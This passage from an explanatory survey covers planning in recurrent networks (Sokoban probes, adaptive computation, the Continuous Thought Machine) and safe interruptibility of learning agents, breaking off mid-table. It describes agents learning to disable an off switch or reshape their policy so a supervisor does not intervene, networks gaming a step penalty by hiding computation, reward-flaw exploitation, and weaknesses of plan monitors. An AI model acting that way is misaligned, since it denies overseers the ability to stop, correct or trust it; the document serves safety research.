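They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual events that the probe caught. Averaged over the five answers, the best probes scored 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the player. Probes that saw the raw contents of the square instead of the hidden state scored only 0.25 and 0.23. This comparison was needed because a probe might work out a route by itself, in which case the plan would be in the probe and not in the network. When the probes could also see the eight surrounding squares, the score for boxes rose to 0.52 with the raw board but only to 0.95 with the hidden state, so most of the hidden state's information was evidently at the square itself.

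Probes for predicting the player's move one, two or up to ten steps ahead did only a little better with the hidden state than with the raw board. So the plan shows where a box will go, but often not when.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a tougher test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights for two billion steps. They took their data from the hardest standard levels and gave each probe all 192 numbers at a square, from both parts of the LSTM memory in all three layers. The probes' F1 scores were 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for the player's directions. The box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. That figure seems to count only moves that took place, so it doesn't measure how often the probe predicted a push that never happened.

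### How a route forms

A year later, part of the same team found that they could read the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through the network's 96 channels by hand. Each channel holds one number for each square of the board. The researchers identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent a direction of travel. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

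The weights between these channels show how a route forms. Imagine a row with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5, so that the box has to go right from squares 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version without the LSTM's gates, the "box right" value r at square x changes like this:

new r(x) = r(x) + 0.5 r(x−1) + 0.5 r(x+1)

The picture of the board first produces a 1 at the box's square, square 2, and a 1 at square 4, beside the target. After one update, square 3 receives half of each, which adds up to 1 and completes the route. The route has grown forward from the box and backward from the target. Negative signals at the target and the walls stop it from extending too far.

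If a wall on square 3 contributes −3, the value there is −2 after the first update. After the second, squares 2 and 4 have each dropped from 1 to 0, and the route has disappeared. In the real network, negative values travel back along a path in much the same way, which clears dead ends and leaves room for another route. Separate weights let a route turn corners, but they are weaker than the weights for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when necessary.

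When the network considers two routes for the same box, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the state at first, but one disappeared within about two moves. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. Earlier, in 2024, the team had found no sign of several plans side by side and concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search among alternatives. Bush and colleagues thought it did, because the decoded maps looked like a search from both ends. The path channels support Bush's view, although the network doesn't seem to score each complete plan as a conventional search program would.

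The network also pursues a slightly different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward function penalizes every step, but the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't depend on its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route connects first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. They consider the DRC an example of a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The mismatch is harmless here, but an observer who knew only the reward would have missed it.

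### Editing the plan

A readable map could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To check, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. The DRC normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

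Edits to the player's path worked in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to the box's route in 56 to 81 percent. Random edits of similar size worked in up to about a third of cases, with a lot of variation, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the short route. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer, where edits to the box's route worked in 81 percent of cases and random edits in 4 percent.

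These levels were handmade and fairly easy. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that simply adding a probe's weights wasn't enough. They calculated the smallest change to the state h that would raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

Here p is the list of the probe's weights for that direction. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the network's next action followed the edit. The middle column counts a case as a success if any of the alternatives worked. The last column gives the equivalent result from the 2025 study, which changed path channels directly in 10,000 situations.

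| What the edit changed | Probe, average over alternatives | Probe, any alternative | Channels, any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Direction of the player | 7.1 | 20.7 | 53.2 |
| Which box moves next | 5.5 | 15.1 | – |
| Which target gets the next box | 4.6 | 13.2 | – |
| The immediate next move | – | – | 99.7 |

The third row shows that a probe can detect information without being a good tool for changing behavior. The probe for the next box had an F1 of 0.74, so the state clearly contains the information, but using the probe to edit the state hardly affected what the network did. Taufeeque and colleagues think their older probes put some weight on channels that merely vary with the plan, which would explain why changing the path channels directly worked better.

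When the researchers stopped editing the network's state, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. It also often didn't follow edits that would have left a box stuck. One possible reason is that the edits changed the state at only one square, while the rest of the map still contained the old plan.

### Extra thinking time

In a "thinking step", researchers show the network the same board again and throw away the move it chooses, so the hidden state goes through three more ticks while the game stays unchanged. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level raised the DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. In the later replication, six steps gave a 4.7 percent gain, and performance dropped slightly with more than 16.

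The probes show why this helps. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps, the decoded map became more accurate over the 15 ticks. They also built levels with the corridor trap described above, 80 for each corridor length. With a corridor of 2 squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without any extra thinking steps. To solve at least half with longer corridors, it needed one step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. One would expect this if a route grows backward from the far end of the corridor and has to reach the entrance before the first push.

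In a related set of 200 levels, the network solved none without extra thinking steps and most with them. Adding the missing arrows to the hidden state by hand could also make it succeed without any of these steps. So the extra steps seem to help by letting the network complete the map.

The DRC sometimes gets extra time without any help from researchers. It walks in a small circle, touches no box and returns to where it started. Each step deducts 0.1 points in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, so a circle of four steps deducts 0.4. Finishing the level earns 10 points. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, the circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

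Several results suggest that this "pacing" gives the plan time to form. The team recorded 13,702 circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. On hard levels, the plan was worse when a circle began, with an F1 of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at the same point in other games. It then improved 60 percent faster per step. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network took the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

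They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some circles are probably accidents, but most seem to be behavior that training rewarded. Unlike some other networks, the DRC has no separate part that determines how long to compute.

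### Stopping and watching the player

Sokoban is an easy game to stop, because the board doesn't change until the player moves. An operator can freeze the network's hidden state and resume later from the same plan. If the operator instead blocks the moves but lets the network keep updating, the network gets extra thinking steps and its plan will change. Someone who wants to examine a suspicious push should freeze the state first.

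A snapshot of the hidden state holds 19,200 numbers for a ten-by-ten board (the playable area plus its outer walls), or about 77 kilobytes at four bytes each. Restarting with an empty state would lose the plan, even though the whole board is visible. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the success rate dropped by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. After a single restart, though, the network could probably rebuild much of its plan if given a few thinking steps before its next move.

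It is less clear what happens if someone changes the board in the meantime, as might happen during an override. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route in five example levels, and the network found another route each time. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it updated its plan in three of five examples and kept to the old route in the other two. They suggest that the network's state may mark some routes as finished. Five chosen examples can't give a failure rate, but they show that the network can keep following an old plan after the board has changed.

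A monitor for this network could draw the map of intended pushes after every tick and raise an alarm if an arrow led into a corner. In the best layer for boxes, about 92 percent of the pushes that Bush's probe predicted were right, and the probe detected about 92 percent of the pushes that happened. That is good for a single square, but if errors were independent, a route of 12 pushes would be completely right only 37 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure may be higher.

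The monitor would be least reliable at the start of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage and the network is still revising its map. An arrow into a corner might disappear two ticks later, so it would make sense to wait until the map settles, or to pause the game and give the network more time to think. Pacing is a useful visible sign that the plan isn't ready, but the DRC also walks in circles after a level has become unsolvable. An observer without access to the hidden state would have to look at the board to tell which is happening.

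More seriously, as with Mamba, someone has to guess what to look for. If Bush and colleagues had looked only for a timetable of future moves, they might have concluded that the network had no plan. Even after the hand inspection, 21 of the 96 channels had no label. The probes also depend on the network's particular weights, so the team had to train new ones for every stage of training it examined. In a system that learns online, a probe could become outdated while in use.

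### Beyond the small grid

The DRC is unusually easy to read because its hidden state has the same layout as the board. The last part of the network accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with readings from probes to test the network on bigger boards. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16, however long it was given to compute. In the later study, the network could solve a 40-by-40 level once the weights that extend a route were multiplied by 1.4.

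Bush and colleagues found similar maps in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a network with no memory, which seems to refine its plan from layer to layer. They also have early results from a simple version of Pac-Man. All of these results come from small grid games. Robots and cars don't have a square of memory for every place they might go, so researchers would have to search the whole state for the plan.

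*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to look for a car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to decode a language model's complete plan in grid worlds. It reads out all the steps at once so that the decoder does as little planning of its own as possible. For agents with memory, even collecting suitable data is a problem, according to *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

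AI may be able to do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six AI agents without internet access a trained Sokoban player and asked them to find out whether such players form plans. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 main findings from Bush's study, on which Chung had also worked. The underlying language models could have seen that study in training, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, since other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings. The agents did best at finding suitable probes. They had more trouble changing the player's behavior through its hidden state, and they didn't discover that it plans from both ends.

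## A network that decides how long to compute: the Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), released in 2025 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a recurrent network that works on one input, such as a photograph or a maze, over many internal steps and produces an answer after each one. Each answer comes with a measure of certainty, so a program can stop the computation early on easy inputs. The Sokoban network, by contrast, gets three updates per move on every level and gains extra time only by walking in circles.

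Adjustable computing time is older than the CTM, and two earlier designs show more clearly how a network can stop itself.

### Learning when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a recurrent network one extra output, a halting unit. After each update n on the same input, this unit produces a number h_n between 0 and 1. The network keeps updating until these numbers add up to nearly one:

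N = the smallest n for which h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n ≥ 0.99

The last update receives the remainder, R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_{N−1}), in place of its own h, so the weights sum to exactly one. The final answer is the average of all N answers with these weights. Without any further pressure, training would favor pondering for as long as possible, because extra steps put off mistakes. Graves therefore added a cost:

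total loss = prediction error + τ (N + R)

Here τ sets the penalty for each step. The engineer has to choose it by hand, and the results depend heavily on it. One test was parity, the odd-or-even task from the Mamba-3 experiments, with up to 64 values presented at once. A network without adaptive time had an error rate of almost 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With adaptive time and τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell under 5 percent.

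In *PonderNet* (2021), Banino, Balaguer and Blundell made the halting output a true probability. λ_n is the chance that the network stops at step n if it hasn't stopped before, so the overall chance of stopping at step n is:

p_n = λ_n × (1 − λ_1) × … × (1 − λ_{n−1})

Suppose the network produces 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 at its first three steps.

| Step | λ, chance of stopping if it gets here | Chance of getting here | p, chance of stopping here |
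|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected number of steps is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. With the same three outputs, Graves's network would always run three steps and blend the answers with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. PonderNet instead makes a random draw after each step and returns the answer from the step where it stops. The same input can take one step in one run and three in another, which makes incidents harder to reproduce.

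PonderNet's training penalises stopping probabilities that stray far from a target distribution, rather than penalising each step. The engineer sets the average of that target, and the choice did not matter much. With a target average of ten steps, the network settled on about three for parity, and it failed only when the target average was about one. After training on inputs of up to 48 values, it was almost always right on inputs of 49 to 96 values and used about five steps, while Graves's method did no better than guessing.

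Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep that number low while running many steps. For example, a network could produce halting outputs of 0.98 at the first step, 0 for the next 48, and 1 at step 50. The expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98, but the network runs all 50 steps because 0.98 is just short of the threshold. The last answer has a weight of 0.02, and the networks compensated by making the numbers behind it so large that they dominated the average. A monitor should therefore count the steps that actually ran. This would not work in PonderNet, because the network would stop at the first step 98 percent of the time.

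### Ticks and synchronisation

In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) built the CTM around the timing of activity inside the network, an idea they took from neuroscience. It has no halting unit. When the input is a photograph, an ordinary image network first computes a set of features, which stay the same while the CTM works on them in ticks, similar to the Sokoban network's internal updates.

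At each tick, an attention step picks out some of the features, and a shared network combines them with the neurons' current activity to produce a new input for every neuron. Each neuron's own tiny network then computes its next activity from its last 10 to 100 inputs. In most networks, a neuron responds only to its current input, using a formula that all neurons share.

The CTM doesn't take its answer directly from the neurons' current activity. It uses synchronisation, a measure of how two neurons' activities have moved together over all the ticks so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the synchronisation of neurons i and j at tick t is:

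S_ij = Σ e^(−r_ij (t − s)) z_i(s) z_j(s), summed over ticks s = 1 to t

Here z is a neuron's activity and r_ij is a learned rate at which the weight of old ticks decays. With r_ij at zero, two neurons whose activities are both 1, −1, 1 have a synchronisation of 3. If the second neuron's activity is −1, 1, −1 instead, the synchronisation is −3. The network computes both its answer and the next attention step from a few thousand of these values.

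A snapshot has to include each neuron's current activity and recent inputs, as well as the synchronisation sums. For the image model, which has 4,096 neurons, that is about 55,000 to 425,000 numbers, depending on how many recent inputs are kept for each neuron, plus the image features.

The "continuous" in the name refers to this internal thinking dimension, according to Sakana AI's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*. Given a photograph, the CTM runs its ticks and stops, much as a chatbot does. It can also run continuously in the usual sense. Darlow and colleagues tried it on the cart-and-pole task with the speeds hidden and carried the neurons' activity over from one moment to the next. It balanced the pole about as well as an LSTM.

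### Certainty as a signal to stop

The CTM's certainty depends on how widely it spreads its probability over the possible labels:

certainty = 1 − H / H_max

H is the entropy of the probabilities, and H_max is its value when all labels are equally likely. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 labels, a network split evenly between four labels would still have a certainty of 0.8. A certainty of 0.5 corresponds to an even split between about 32 labels.

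For each image, training averages the errors at two ticks, the one with the smallest error and the one with the highest certainty. This encourages the network to be certain when it is right, without penalizing it for taking longer. The trained model's first choice was correct for 72.47 percent of ImageNet images, and the correct label was among its top five for 89.89 percent. Darlow and colleagues weren't aiming for a record. The model reached a certainty of 0.8 on most images in fewer than 10 of the 50 ticks. On some images it never reached 0.8, so a program that waits for that level also needs a limit on the number of ticks.

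Hannagan (2026) points out in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* that the CTM's released image model always runs 50 ticks and cannot stop early. The network outputs its certainty, but someone has to write a separate rule to end the loop. Sakana AI therefore overstates the model's ability when it says the CTM can "decide to spend less time thinking on simpler images".

Certainty is an imperfect guide to when the network should stop. Darlow and colleagues found the model well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities, averaged over the ticks, roughly matched how often it was right. But Hannagan found that certainty can rise for the wrong reason. In one test, the neurons' activity stayed frozen after the fourth tick while the synchronisation sums kept adding the same values. Final certainty was 0.98, slightly above its normal 0.95, but accuracy fell from 73 to 28 percent. When Hannagan rescaled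 the outputs to a constant size, certainty was high from the first tick onwards. Much of the usual rise in certainty therefore seems to come from the outputs getting larger, with little new evidence behind it.

If a fault or a careless operator freezes the neurons during a pause while the sums keep updating, a certainty threshold won't detect the problem and may end the computation on a wrong answer.

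The CTM's attention maps also need careful interpretation. Sakana AI presents them as showing how the model reasons, with attention moving over a gorilla's eyes, nose and mouth. But when Hannagan replaced each image's attention queries with those computed for a different image, accuracy fell only from 72.3 to 67.5 percent. Attention therefore appears to follow mostly the same schedule for every image. However, Hannagan studied only one image model, and a fixed schedule could hardly explain what the CTM does in mazes.

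### Mazes and a successor

In the maze test, the CTM receives a picture of a 39-by-39 maze and has to output up to 100 moves at once. It gets no information about where each feature lies in the picture. Its attention follows the route from the start towards the goal, and when Darlow and colleagues ran it for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the route past the hundredth move. They got nearly perfect results on longer paths by restarting the model from wherever its last route ended, though accuracy fell on 99-by-99 mazes.

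A retest by some of the same researchers gave less favorable results. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models, with about 10 million weights and 50 ticks. They compared the CTM with a successor, the Continuous Memory Machine (CMM), which adds a long-term memory and uses transformer blocks to update it. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

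| Network | Correct moves, percent | Entirely correct mazes, percent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50.6 ± 10.1 | 2.7 ± 1.7 |
| CTM | 88.8 ± 8.3 | 37.4 ± 38.7 |
| CMM | 96.3 ± 3.8 | 61.6 ± 35.0 |

On mazes, the CTM and CMM both do far better than the LSTM, but the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between training runs. The best CMM solved 90.7 percent of mazes. Its long-term memory probably wasn't the reason, since Regan and colleagues found that the part of the CMM that chooses the next activity read nothing from that memory on mazes. On a 100-label version of ImageNet, the CTM scored 89.4 percent and the CMM and LSTM each scored 89.7 percent, so the choice of recurrent network made almost no difference on that task.

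### A reasoning state carried through a changing maze

The mazes above don't change while the network computes. *HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) uses mazes with doors that open and close as the agent walks. The agent is based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku with two recurrent modules, one updating slowly and the other quickly.

The original model does have a learned rule for stopping. After each round of updates, called a segment, an extra output estimates the value of halting and of continuing. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the model halts when halting has the higher value and a minimum number of segments has passed, or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this gives similar accuracy to a fixed number of steps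 with much less computation on average. But a critique, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), found that the original code used the learned rule only in training and always ran the model to the maximum in testing.

That would be a serious mistake for some networks. *PAR* (2026) describes recurrent models that track a changing arrangement of objects. On problems 16 times longer than those in training, they answered correctly after the right number of steps, but accuracy fell to nearly zero within a few more. A learned stopping rule reached 92.9 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for a model given the exact stopping point. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) distinguishes whether a computation has settled from whether the next step would break a correct answer. A monitor that waits for the network's values to stop changing may therefore let it run past the correct answer.

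Dang and Rawlinson turned off the learned stopping to make the computation easier to study, and allowed at most eight recurrent steps per move. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning alone. In the "carry Z" version, the reasoning state z at the end of one move is the starting point for the next. In the "reset Z" version, z starts every move as a random vector.

HRM-Agent has 541,186 weights and is made largely of transformer parts. Its slow and fast modules are both stacks of transformer blocks. This design comes from the original model, which has four layers in each stack, as *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) explains. An ordinary fully connected network then estimates the value of each of the four possible moves. The transformer blocks relate the 121 squares of the maze to one another at a single moment, while z carries information through time, which makes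 the agent recurrent.

In the harder environment, each of five doors has a 5 percent chance of changing at every step. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent per step, so the agent rarely completes a typical ten-step route without a change. It still reached the goal in about 99 percent of episodes. Carrying the state over sped up learning in four of five training runs. It also left less to compute because z started closer to its final value, although the gap was larger when a door had just changed.

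That pattern fits an agent that keeps a plan and revises it when necessary. The evidence is indirect, because Dang and Rawlinson measured how far z moved but, unlike Bush and colleagues with the Sokoban network, didn't decode a route from it. Losing z in a shutdown would probably do little harm here. Every episode starts from a random vector at a random place, so an agent that restarts halfway through a maze is in much the same situation as at the start of an episode. If the agent couldn't see the whole maze at once, though, z might be its only record of the parts it had left behind.

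### Whether it stops, and whether anyone can prove it

The systems in this section differ mainly in whether the network stops by itself. Whether an outside limit stops it and whether someone can prove beforehand that it will stop are separate questions.

| System | Stops by itself | Outside limit |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's network | Yes, when the halting outputs reach 0.99 | 100 updates in most tests |
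| PonderNet | Yes, by a random draw at each step | A maximum number of steps |
| CTM for images | No, unless a user adds a certainty rule | 50 ticks |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | It can, but the original tests ignored the rule | A maximum number of segments |
| HRM-Agent | No, with learned stopping switched off | 8 recurrent steps per move |

The outside limit makes it easy to prove that the computation ends, because it caps the number of steps and each step takes a finite time. Without the limit, a learned halting rule might never trigger. If Graves's halting outputs were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, halving each time, their sum would approach 0.8 and never reach the 0.99 needed to stop.

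In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts stopping and stopping if it predicts running forever. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's prediction about it is wrong either way, so the checker can't exist.

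Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assume that people have written down a perfectly reliable strategy for preventing harm, and ask whether a program could guarantee containment. It would have to determine whether any given program will harm people. If a harmful action is added to the end of an arbitrary harmless program, the combination does harm if and only if the original program halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

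The proof is sound, but it is about a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A cautious checker can reject any program it can't verify, though it will then reject some harmless ones. People can also prove things about particular designs. In the network that Graves used for parity, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are fixed after training, so the halting output can't drop below some positive minimum. If that minimum were 0.001, the network would stop within 990 steps, even without an outside limit.

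Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) base their reply on this difference in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. They therefore argue that engineers should choose architectures that guarantee alignment from the start and require every system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. A step limit easily meets the second requirement. Guaranteeing alignment is much harder, though no longer because of Turing's theorem. If a network runs for at most 50 ticks on inputs of a fixed size, someone could in principle test it on every input. But a 39-by-39 grid of black and white squares has about 10^458 possible patterns, and the tester would still need a definition of harm.

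A bounded computation can also do damage with its first output. A CTM can stop within its limit and give the wrong label. For a moving machine, the limit is still valuable because it guarantees that a command arrives in time. If each tick took one millisecond, the cart's controller could run at most 20 ticks per cycle, and a CTM would have an answer ready when time ran out.

However, the limit applies to each decision separately, and the next decision follows immediately. HRM-Agent computes for at most eight steps, moves one square and starts again. A cart controller with the same limit would keep sending 50 commands a second. An operator usually has to stop this outer loop of repeated decisions, and an agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being interrupted.

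## A learner that may come to avoid the off switch

Interrupting an agent while it is still learning can teach it behavior its designers did not intend. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the places where they happen or to disable the switch. It may instead learn to provoke interruptions if they increase its reward. Whether this happens depends largely on the learning algorithm, and two classic algorithms differ in this respect because of one term in a formula.

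*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. Ignoring the time spent walking, a trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards will tend to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the effect on its rewards is the same as if carrying boxes were the less important job. The bias can also go the other way. If the person always put the robot down beside an easy pile of boxes, it might learn to go out in the rain.

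This can only happen while the weights are changing, so it affects training and systems that learn online.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to stop treating the interruption as something that the world does to the agent. In their scheme, the agent briefly follows a different policy, as if it had chosen to. The scheme has three parts. I(s), a number between 0 and 1, determines whether an interruption should start in situation s. π_INT is the policy that the agent follows during an interruption, such as stepping back from a cliff. θ is an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a in situation s, the combined policy is:

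INT(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

Suppose the agent's own policy is always to go forward, the interruption policy is always to turn back, I is 1 and θ is 0.9. The agent then turns back 90 percent of the time and goes forward the other 10 percent.

θ isn't the probability that somebody presses the button. It is the probability that a press works, so the scheme deliberately lets some presses fail. If every press worked, the agent might never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it. θ has to rise towards 1 over time, so failures become rarer.

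An agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, there is some schedule for θ under which its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for the original task. To check this, we suppose that interruptions end at time t and compare the value of the agent's own policy from then on with that of the best policy. The gap must shrink to zero as t grows, though a weaker version of the definition requires this only of the average gap. The agent should therefore learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, which leaves it no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

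### One term in two formulas

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When the agent has taken the action, received reward r and arrived in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if the operator forced it.

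In a simple example, an agent at a fork chooses between a detour worth 0.8 and a short route to a corridor. The short route gives no reward, but in the corridor, going forward earns 1 and turning back earns 0. Either action ends the attempt. The operator turns the agent back half the time it enters the corridor. To keep the numbers simple, the discount factor γ is 1 and the agent has stopped exploring.

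In the corridor, both algorithms learn that going forward is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. Interruptions don't disturb these estimates, because the agent records what it did, which was to turn back for 0. At the fork, the estimates for the short route settle at:

Q-learning: 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

Sarsa: 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Q-learning keeps taking the short route because it estimates that route's value at 1 and the detour's at 0.8. Sarsa takes the detour and no longer meets the operator. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 1 for the short route, a single interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate to 0.9, and an undisturbed attempt then raises it to 0.91. Q-learning's estimate stays at 1 throughout. If the operator interrupts with probability p, Sarsa estimates the short route's value at 1 − p, so it takes the detour once p is above 20 percent.

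Sarsa earns more reward by avoiding the interruption. It gets 0.8 per attempt, while Q-learning gets 0.5 because it keeps walking into the same interruption. An operator would still prefer Q-learning here, because Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid being stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. In "Safe Sarsa", the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced on it. In the corridor, the agent's own policy is to go forward, so the short route is worth 1 again.

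All of this depends on what is logged. If a person pushes the agent back by hand and the step is still logged as "forward, reward 0", the estimate for going forward drops to 0.5, and Q-learning takes the detour too. An operator who overrides a learning system should therefore make sure it learns from the command the machine carried out, not the one the policy sent.

### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning covers tasks with bounded rewards and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often while its choices become less and less random.

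Interruptions get in the way of that last condition. In one schedule that satisfies it, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. If there are two actions, the chance that the agent picks a particular one at random and nobody stops it is:

½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

These chances add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but very slowly. Over the first 10,000 visits, the agent tries an action that doesn't currently look best about five times on average. By then θ has reached 0.99, so one press in a hundred still fails, which is a high failure rate for a robot at the edge of a cliff. The theorem describes behavior in the limit and guarantees little about an agent after a realistic amount of training.

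Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker version for an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine can run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can have the same property. Their definition also doesn't suit scheduled interruptions. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

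### Off switches in small worlds

The first well-known test came a year later, in DeepMind's November 2017 blog post *Specifying AI safety problems*. An agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal, and an interruption may stop it on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. DeepMind tested two standard agents of the time. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly according to how well its actions turn out, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, went straight to the goal.

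The team's explanation was that A2C and Sarsa learn "on-policy", estimating the value of the behavior they are currently following, while Q-learning learns "off-policy", estimating the value of the best behavior regardless of what it is currently doing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not determine which algorithms learn to avoid the off switch.

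Their framework, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the reinforcement learning loop. The function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. It can represent an operator's override, a filter that blocks dangerous commands, or a worn motor. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who examines the network's internal numbers before letting the network continue.

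Langlois and Everitt then distinguish two on-policy versions of Sarsa that use different next actions in the update. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action carried out. "Virtual Sarsa" draws the next action from the agent's own policy, much like Safe Sarsa, so it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy.

They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out variants of a whole policy and favors those that collect the most reward. Because it takes full account of overrides, it has an incentive to avoid them, either by changing the situation, for example by disabling a switch, or by changing its own policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Empirical Sarsa has only the first incentive, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

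The Simulation-Oversight experiment shows this difference. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it ends up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same choices earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The average rewards in the table follow from these numbers.

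| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
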